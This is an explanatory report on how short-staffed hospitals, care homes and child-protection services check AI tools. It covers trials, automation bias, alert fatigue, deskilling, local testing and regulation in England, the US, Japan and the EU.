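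The tool had calculated that staff had taken children into custody in 39% of similar cases. It had not calculated how many of the children left at home were later hurt. A removal rate that high might even have been a reason for concern. But the figure was easy to misread, and *Girl dies from abuse after AI system computed she was likely safe* (Aitken, 2023) gives a common misreading in its headline.

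A shortage can make this kind of figure worse. Suppose 60 out of 100 children in similar circumstances needed protection, but the centres had enough staff and places for only 39. A tool trained on those decisions would show 39%, and the next official might conclude that custody was usually unnecessary. The tool would then repeat the effects of the shortage even after the centres had hired more people.

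Mie's governor, Katsuyuki Ichimi, told reporters that "the AI figures are only for reference" and stressed the judgement of the staff in charge. He said he could not yet conclude whether the prefecture had used the data properly, and he planned to refer the question to an outside committee.

The known facts do not establish that the tool caused the girl's death. Officials might well have made the same decision without it. More than a year passed between the 39% figure and her death, and what officials did during that time may have mattered more. To find out whether the figure influenced them, an investigator would need to know what they thought before they saw it. Few services record this, although staff could write down their own judgement before opening the tool, as radiologists using the English chest X-ray tools were supposed to do.

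### What the successful checks had in common

The Swedish trial, LungIMPACT and the Japanese agency's test all produced useful results, although only two of the tools passed or failed overall. The British breast screening trial is also designed to produce useful results.

| Case | Staff in short supply | Test | Who could refuse the tool | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, Sweden | Breast radiologists | Randomised trial, 105,934 women | Regional health authorities | Some cancers found later, and more reading for radiologists |
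| Breast screening, UK | People who read mammograms | Randomised trial, 660,000 women planned | Ministers, with expert advice | About 2,000 cancers a year found later in England, if AI meets the trial's target |
| Chest X-rays, England | Radiologists and radiographers | Randomised trial, 93,326 X-rays | NHS England and hospitals, while NICE could only advise | Slower reports, but no clear delay in diagnosis |
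| Child protection, Japan | Child protection staff | 100 cases | The Children and Families Agency | None apparent, given the error rate |

In all three completed tests, people kept doing the work that the AI was meant to help with. Swedish radiologists still read every mammogram, English ones still reported on every X-ray, and Japanese staff still decided which children to protect, so a bad result would not have left that work undone. But researchers could not properly test Epic's sepsis model in hospitals that had come to depend on it, because they could not hide its alerts from staff.

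The researchers also measured more than speed. If LungIMPACT had measured only reporting times, it would have looked like a success, with results 13 hours sooner. In Sweden, the saving in radiologists' time would have looked just as good if the AI had missed cancers. Only the two-year follow-up could rule out a large increase in missed cancers.

Good tests don't have to take much of frontline workers' time. Researchers in England randomised whole days and took most of their data from existing records. The Japanese agency needed only 100 cases. The big exception was LungIMPACT's expert review of disagreements. At two minutes each, 26,505 reviews would take almost 900 hours, which few hospitals could spare without research funding.

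These are only a few cases, and they exclude services with no capacity for a trial. But the difference between England and Japan suggests that a good test achieves little unless someone with the power to stop a tool is willing to act on the result. Japan's Children and Families Agency controlled the national rollout and halted it despite having spent 1 billion yen. In England, NICE had asked the right questions about chest X-rays in 2023, but it did not control the fund, and ministers expanded the programme after the best trial had found no benefit for cancer diagnosis.

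## Can short-staffed organisations check the AI they use?

Checking AI takes staff time, which short-staffed organisations lack, so most check it only partly. Few hospitals or care homes will run a trial like the Swedish one in breast screening. Instead, they rely on staff to review the AI's advice, on a local test of its accuracy, or on conditional approval, where a regulator allows early use while the maker collects evidence. Human review suffers most when staff are busy. Organisations can make local testing much cheaper by sharing it. Conditional approval moves some of the work to the maker, but hospitals still have to supply data, and someone has to be willing to withdraw a tool that performs poorly.

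### What doctors do with wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a worker to follow a machine's bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. Researchers have mostly studied cases of bad advice, which are easier to set up in an experiment.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Half saw error-free suggestions, and the other half saw suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those exposed to the mistakes scored about 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the others. Their training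 and their freedom to ignore the chatbot were not enough to protect them. However, they had no patient to examine, and an examination might have made some of the mistakes obvious.

Experience helps people check AI, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating.

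| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The "AI" was a simulation. Its first ten suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists would probably soon stop trusting a real product with that error rate.

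Showing the sources behind an AI's advice can help and harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the study did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

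Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI. In 12 (0.2%), they adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help looked no different from those of physicians without it. This suggests that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments, although the trial did not plant errors.

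The main reason for the low figure in pathology is that the AI was rarely wrong. The risk from bad advice is roughly:

Harm per case = chance the AI is wrong × chance the worker would have been right × chance she switches to the AI's answer

The pathology AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assessments (2.3%), and it misled pathologists in a tenth of those. If a less accurate tool were wrong 20% of the time and its errors misled staff just as often, it would mislead them in 2% of all cases, or one in 50. Human review that is a reasonable safeguard for a well-tested tool can therefore be a poor one for an under-validated tool, even if the reviewers are equally careful.

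### Less time for each check

A shortage reduces the time available for each review. If a general practice uses AI to rate patients' requests and staff check the ratings:

Minutes per check = number of reviewers × minutes each can spare ÷ number of requests

| Reviewers with an hour to spare | Requests a day | Time for each check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 60 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 120 | 1 minute |
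| 1 | 240 | 15 seconds |

The practice may still tell patients that a person reviews every rating. That would be true in the last row, but 15 seconds is barely enough time to read the patient's message.

Some evidence suggests that hurried reviewers rely more on AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. In about 7% of cases, the experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger, and the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, so a service that replaces senior staff with beginners may lose some of this protection.

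If a proper check takes three minutes, two reviewers with an hour each can check 40 requests a day. With 120 requests, they can rush all of them or check a third properly. If 5% of the ratings are wrong, there will be six errors, and a random third of the requests will contain about two of them. Checking that third would give the practice a useful estimate of how often its AI is wrong, but it would not protect the other four patients. A sensible compromise might be to check every request that the AI would send away from the practice, plus a small random sample of the rest.

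Alert fatigue leads to the opposite mistake. When most alerts are false, staff learn to dismiss them, including the correct ones. Only about one in eight alerts from Epic's first sepsis model was correct. If a ward got 40 such alerts in a shift, five of them correct, and each took five minutes to check, checking them all would take three hours and 20 minutes. A nurse with one hour could check 12. If she picked them at random, she would find one or two of the five patients with sepsis on average.

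### When a nurse disagrees with the software

Human review is a safeguard only if reviewers can act on what they find. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when the computer flagged a new patient for sepsis. Scientific American reports that the patient was an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and that the nurse in charge told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing and a large dose of fluid could harm her. When he objected, his supervisor told him to follow the protocol, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. The plan changed only after a nearby physician stepped in.

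Ms Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis in California, had a similar problem with less at stake. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that she doubted a sepsis alert but believed she needed a physician's approval to override it and might face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, and the test was negative. UC Davis replied that its protocols are recommendations, and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they clearly breach standards of care. If both accounts are accurate, she was allowed to override the alert but did not know it.

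These are individual stories from people willing to speak to reporters, so they do not show how often nurses are right when they disagree with an alert. The software might also be right when a tired nurse is wrong. But Hart's account shows how a shortage could weaken this safeguard, because he needed a physician close enough to notice.

Some nurses in New York won AI safeguards in their contracts for the first time, according to their union, NYSNA, after a 41-day strike that began on 12 January 2026. The contracts let nurses use their own clinical judgement when they disagree with an AI recommendation. But the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a critic of the deal, points out that if AI directly reduces the number of employees, management only has to discuss with the union how to avoid this.

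Giving nurses the right to override AI costs a hospital almost nothing. Fierce Healthcare's *NYC's largest nurse strike ends after 41 days with NewYork-Presbyterian deal* reports that several hospitals serving New York's poorer patients reached tentative agreements, which included AI terms, without a strike. But nurses need time to use the right, so the staffing increases the union says it won (Fortune, 2026) may do as much for safety as the AI clause.

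### Do staff lose the skill to check?

A reviewer also needs to be able to do the task without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

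Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall in adenoma detection. The change in patients' sex does not explain it either, because the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. But the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and patients may have differed in other ways. Doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before.

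Another result makes deskilling harder to establish. *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (Hospital + Healthcare, 2025) reports that when doctors at the same centres used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That is also below the original 28.4%, although AI usually raises detection. A review of 44 randomised trials, cited by Zhou, found a rate of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Either the Polish doctors' skills had declined enough to cancel out the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

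A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
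|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rate without AI was about the same as before, so they had neither lost nor gained skill. For the experienced doctors, a fall to about 23% is still within the margin of error, and that would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland. In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 patients at one centre over three years and found no decline in detection during examinations without AI.

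The evidence for deskilling is therefore mixed, and three months may be too short for a real loss of skill. Cutting posts or training is more certain to cause one. If a hospital stops training people to read X-rays, it will have nobody to check the AI, and nobody to take over if the supplier goes bankrupt, as one did in England's chest X-ray programme. A hospital can limit both risks by having staff do some cases without AI and comparing their results over time.

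### Which hospitals test their AI?

Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*).

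Chang and colleagues, using the same survey, found that 63% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, which is close to Nong's 61%. They also found that 80% had tested at least some, so Nong's figure does not mean that the other 39% tested nothing. By 2024 the share that had tested most or all of their models had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. That year 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias.

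Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals with higher profit margins tested their models more often, as did hospitals that built their own. Nong and colleagues think the hospitals that built their own tested more because building a model and testing one take similar skills. The 2024 figures also show large gaps between other kinds of hospital.

| Hospitals with predictive AI | Tested most or all models for accuracy | For bias | Monitored most or all after adoption |
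|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| All others | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Leading supplier's record software | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Other suppliers' record software | 52% | 45% | 49% |

In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems. Combined with the testing rates, these shares imply that about one in five hospitals in each group used predictive AI without reporting that it had tested most of its models for accuracy. So although independent hospitals test less, their patients are not clearly more exposed to untested AI. That could change quickly if these hospitals adopt AI without gaining staff to test it.

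The survey records whether a hospital tested its models, but not how well it tested them or what it did with the results. In one useful test, Zhou's unit at Stanford tried AI for colonoscopy for three months. It found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with AI and 41.8% without, so it did not keep the system. A hospital without Stanford's researchers might have relied on the 44 trials and bought the system.

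### What a silent trial costs, and how to share it

A silent trial is much cheaper if staff do not have to check every resident for missed cases. Suppose a group of care homes wants to test a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a condition that affects 2% of residents. To see 50 cases, it needs 2,500 residents. With 40 of the 50 caught, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, which is imprecise but enough to reject a poor tool. At ten minutes per check, the work would be:

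| Who staff check | Check everyone | Search records first |
|---|---|---|
| 285 residents with an alert | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| 2,215 residents without an alert | 369 hours | 18 hours |
| Total | 417 hours | 66 hours |

The quicker method uses a computer search for signs of a missed case, such as a hospital admission or a new prescription. The table assumes the search picks out 5% of the residents who had no alert, and that staff check only those. This method saves about 350 hours but cannot find cases that nobody recorded. Staff could look for those by also fully checking a small random sample.

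Ten similar homes can reduce the work further by testing the same product together, so that each spends about seven hours instead of 66. A home with 60 residents could not do the test alone in any reasonable time, because it would expect only about one case. Japan's facility committees could organise joint tests, since homes must already have people who study accidents.

Several organisations offer some form of shared testing. FIND's independent evaluation of tuberculosis software spares clinics from comparing products themselves. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares AI results with radiologists' reports at many sites, so a hospital can see whether its tool performs unusually badly. Epic has released free software that helps hospitals test models on their own records. These services reduce the need for statisticians, but someone at the hospital still has to supply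 usable data and read the results.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on evaluating health care AI, argues that tests must be local because most prediction failures, such as the Epic sepsis model's, are caused by differences between the patients a model is tested on and those it is used on. This is a good reason not to rely on a shared test alone, but it doesn't mean every hospital must start from scratch. A shared test can eliminate weak products and show how much performance varies between sites. Each hospital can then run a shorter check for local problems, such as missing data or too many false alarms.

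### Does the promised evidence arrive?

Conditional approval allows a tool to be used while the missing evidence is still being collected. England's NICE introduced early value assessments in 2022 to let patients benefit sooner from products that meet an important need but lack full evidence. NICE can recommend a product for a limited period, with a plan setting out what the companies must find out, or restrict it to research.

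Chest X-ray AI is the clearest case in which evidence became available, but ministers expanded the programme despite LungIMPACT's disappointing result. One hospital stopped using its tool only because the supplier had failed.

The AI tools for fractures will be a better test of the scheme. Their two-year approval began in January 2025, so NICE will soon have to decide whether the companies have provided enough evidence. If they haven't, hospitals that rely on the tools will press NICE for more time. The approval would be more credible if NICE had said in advance what result would end it, such as no reduction in missed fractures in urgent care.

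Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a different kind of scheme called the AI Airlock. Launched in 2024, it is a regulatory sandbox in which companies and the regulator work out how to test products that don't fit existing rules well. Taking part does not give a company permission to sell its product, so there is no approval to withdraw. The first group of five included a service from Newton's Tree that monitors other companies' AI in hospitals for falling performance. If that works, it could do some of the checking that short-staffed hospitals cannot. But a sandbox mainly shows regulators what evidence to ask for, so patients benefit only if regulators go on to require that evidence.

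Utah has gone further by letting AI make a decision that normally requires a clinician. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The list excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse, such as opioid painkillers. The trial is meant to keep patients from running out of medicine while they wait for an appointment, and to give doctors more time for other work. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI can renew prescriptions in that class by itself.

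Reviewing the first cases is a sensible use of scarce doctors, because it concentrates their time where least is known. But 250 cases cannot rule out uncommon errors. If the doctors find no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%:

Highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases with no errors = 3 ÷ 250

At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 dangerous ones. Some drugs also become dangerous gradually, for instance as a patient's kidneys fail, and a doctor who checks the renewal on the day may see no sign of this. Utah would learn more if doctors kept checking a random sample of renewals and linked renewals to later hospital admissions. It would also need to compare the AI's renewals with doctors' ordinary ones, since a busy doctor may approve a repeat prescription with little thought.

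### What American makers must show before use

In the United States, much of the software that advises clinicians never goes through this kind of approval. A 2016 law exempts such software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out. In brief, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

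On 6 January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made the exemption easier to use. Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gives a single recommendation as a likely medical device, partly because a single answer encourages automation bias. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the other conditions are met. It does not define that phrase, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The next day the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports. Makers of software that still counts as a device must show that it is safe and effective, but they have less official advice on how to do so.

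The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. There are stronger arguments for the new guidance than Makary's. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that Congress had not written into the law (Covington, 2026). And if clinical guidelines recommend only one drug for a condition, requiring software to list several would not make anyone safer.

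The change is also limited. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says the overall framework remains intact, and CITI Program says software that reads images or is meant for patients and caregivers generally still counts as a device.

The condition about independent review is weak because it requires the maker to design the software so that a clinician can check its reasoning, but does not require that the clinician have time to do so. The same product could therefore be exempt both in a hospital where doctors spend five minutes on each recommendation and in one where they spend 15 seconds. Even doctors who read the basis for a recommendation may miss an error, since the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues were most easily misled when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. A short-staffed hospital that buys exempt software should assume that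 no regulator has checked its accuracy.

### Europe has postponed its rules

The European Union's AI Act will require more, but later than planned. It classes some AI as high-risk, including software that triages emergency patients and AI in many medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage known risks, document how the system works, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This duty directly affects staffing, although the Act sets no minimum time per case.

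An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, moved the deadlines.

| High-risk AI | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* places medical devices in the later group. The official reason for the delay is practical. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that companies should have the necessary standards and guidelines before they must comply with the requirements. Without those standards, a small company might spend heavily on tests that regulators later reject, and hospitals would struggle to tell good documentation from bad.

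Europe's medical-device law still applies in the meantime, so a maker of diagnostic software must already have clinical evidence. The delay matters more for tools outside that law, such as some monitoring devices sold as welfare equipment, though many of those may not count as high-risk under the AI Act either. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its requirements take effect, unless the maker later changes their design significantly. A care provider that signs a long contract in 2027 could therefore have a tool that never has to meet those requirements, unless the provider writes them into the contract.
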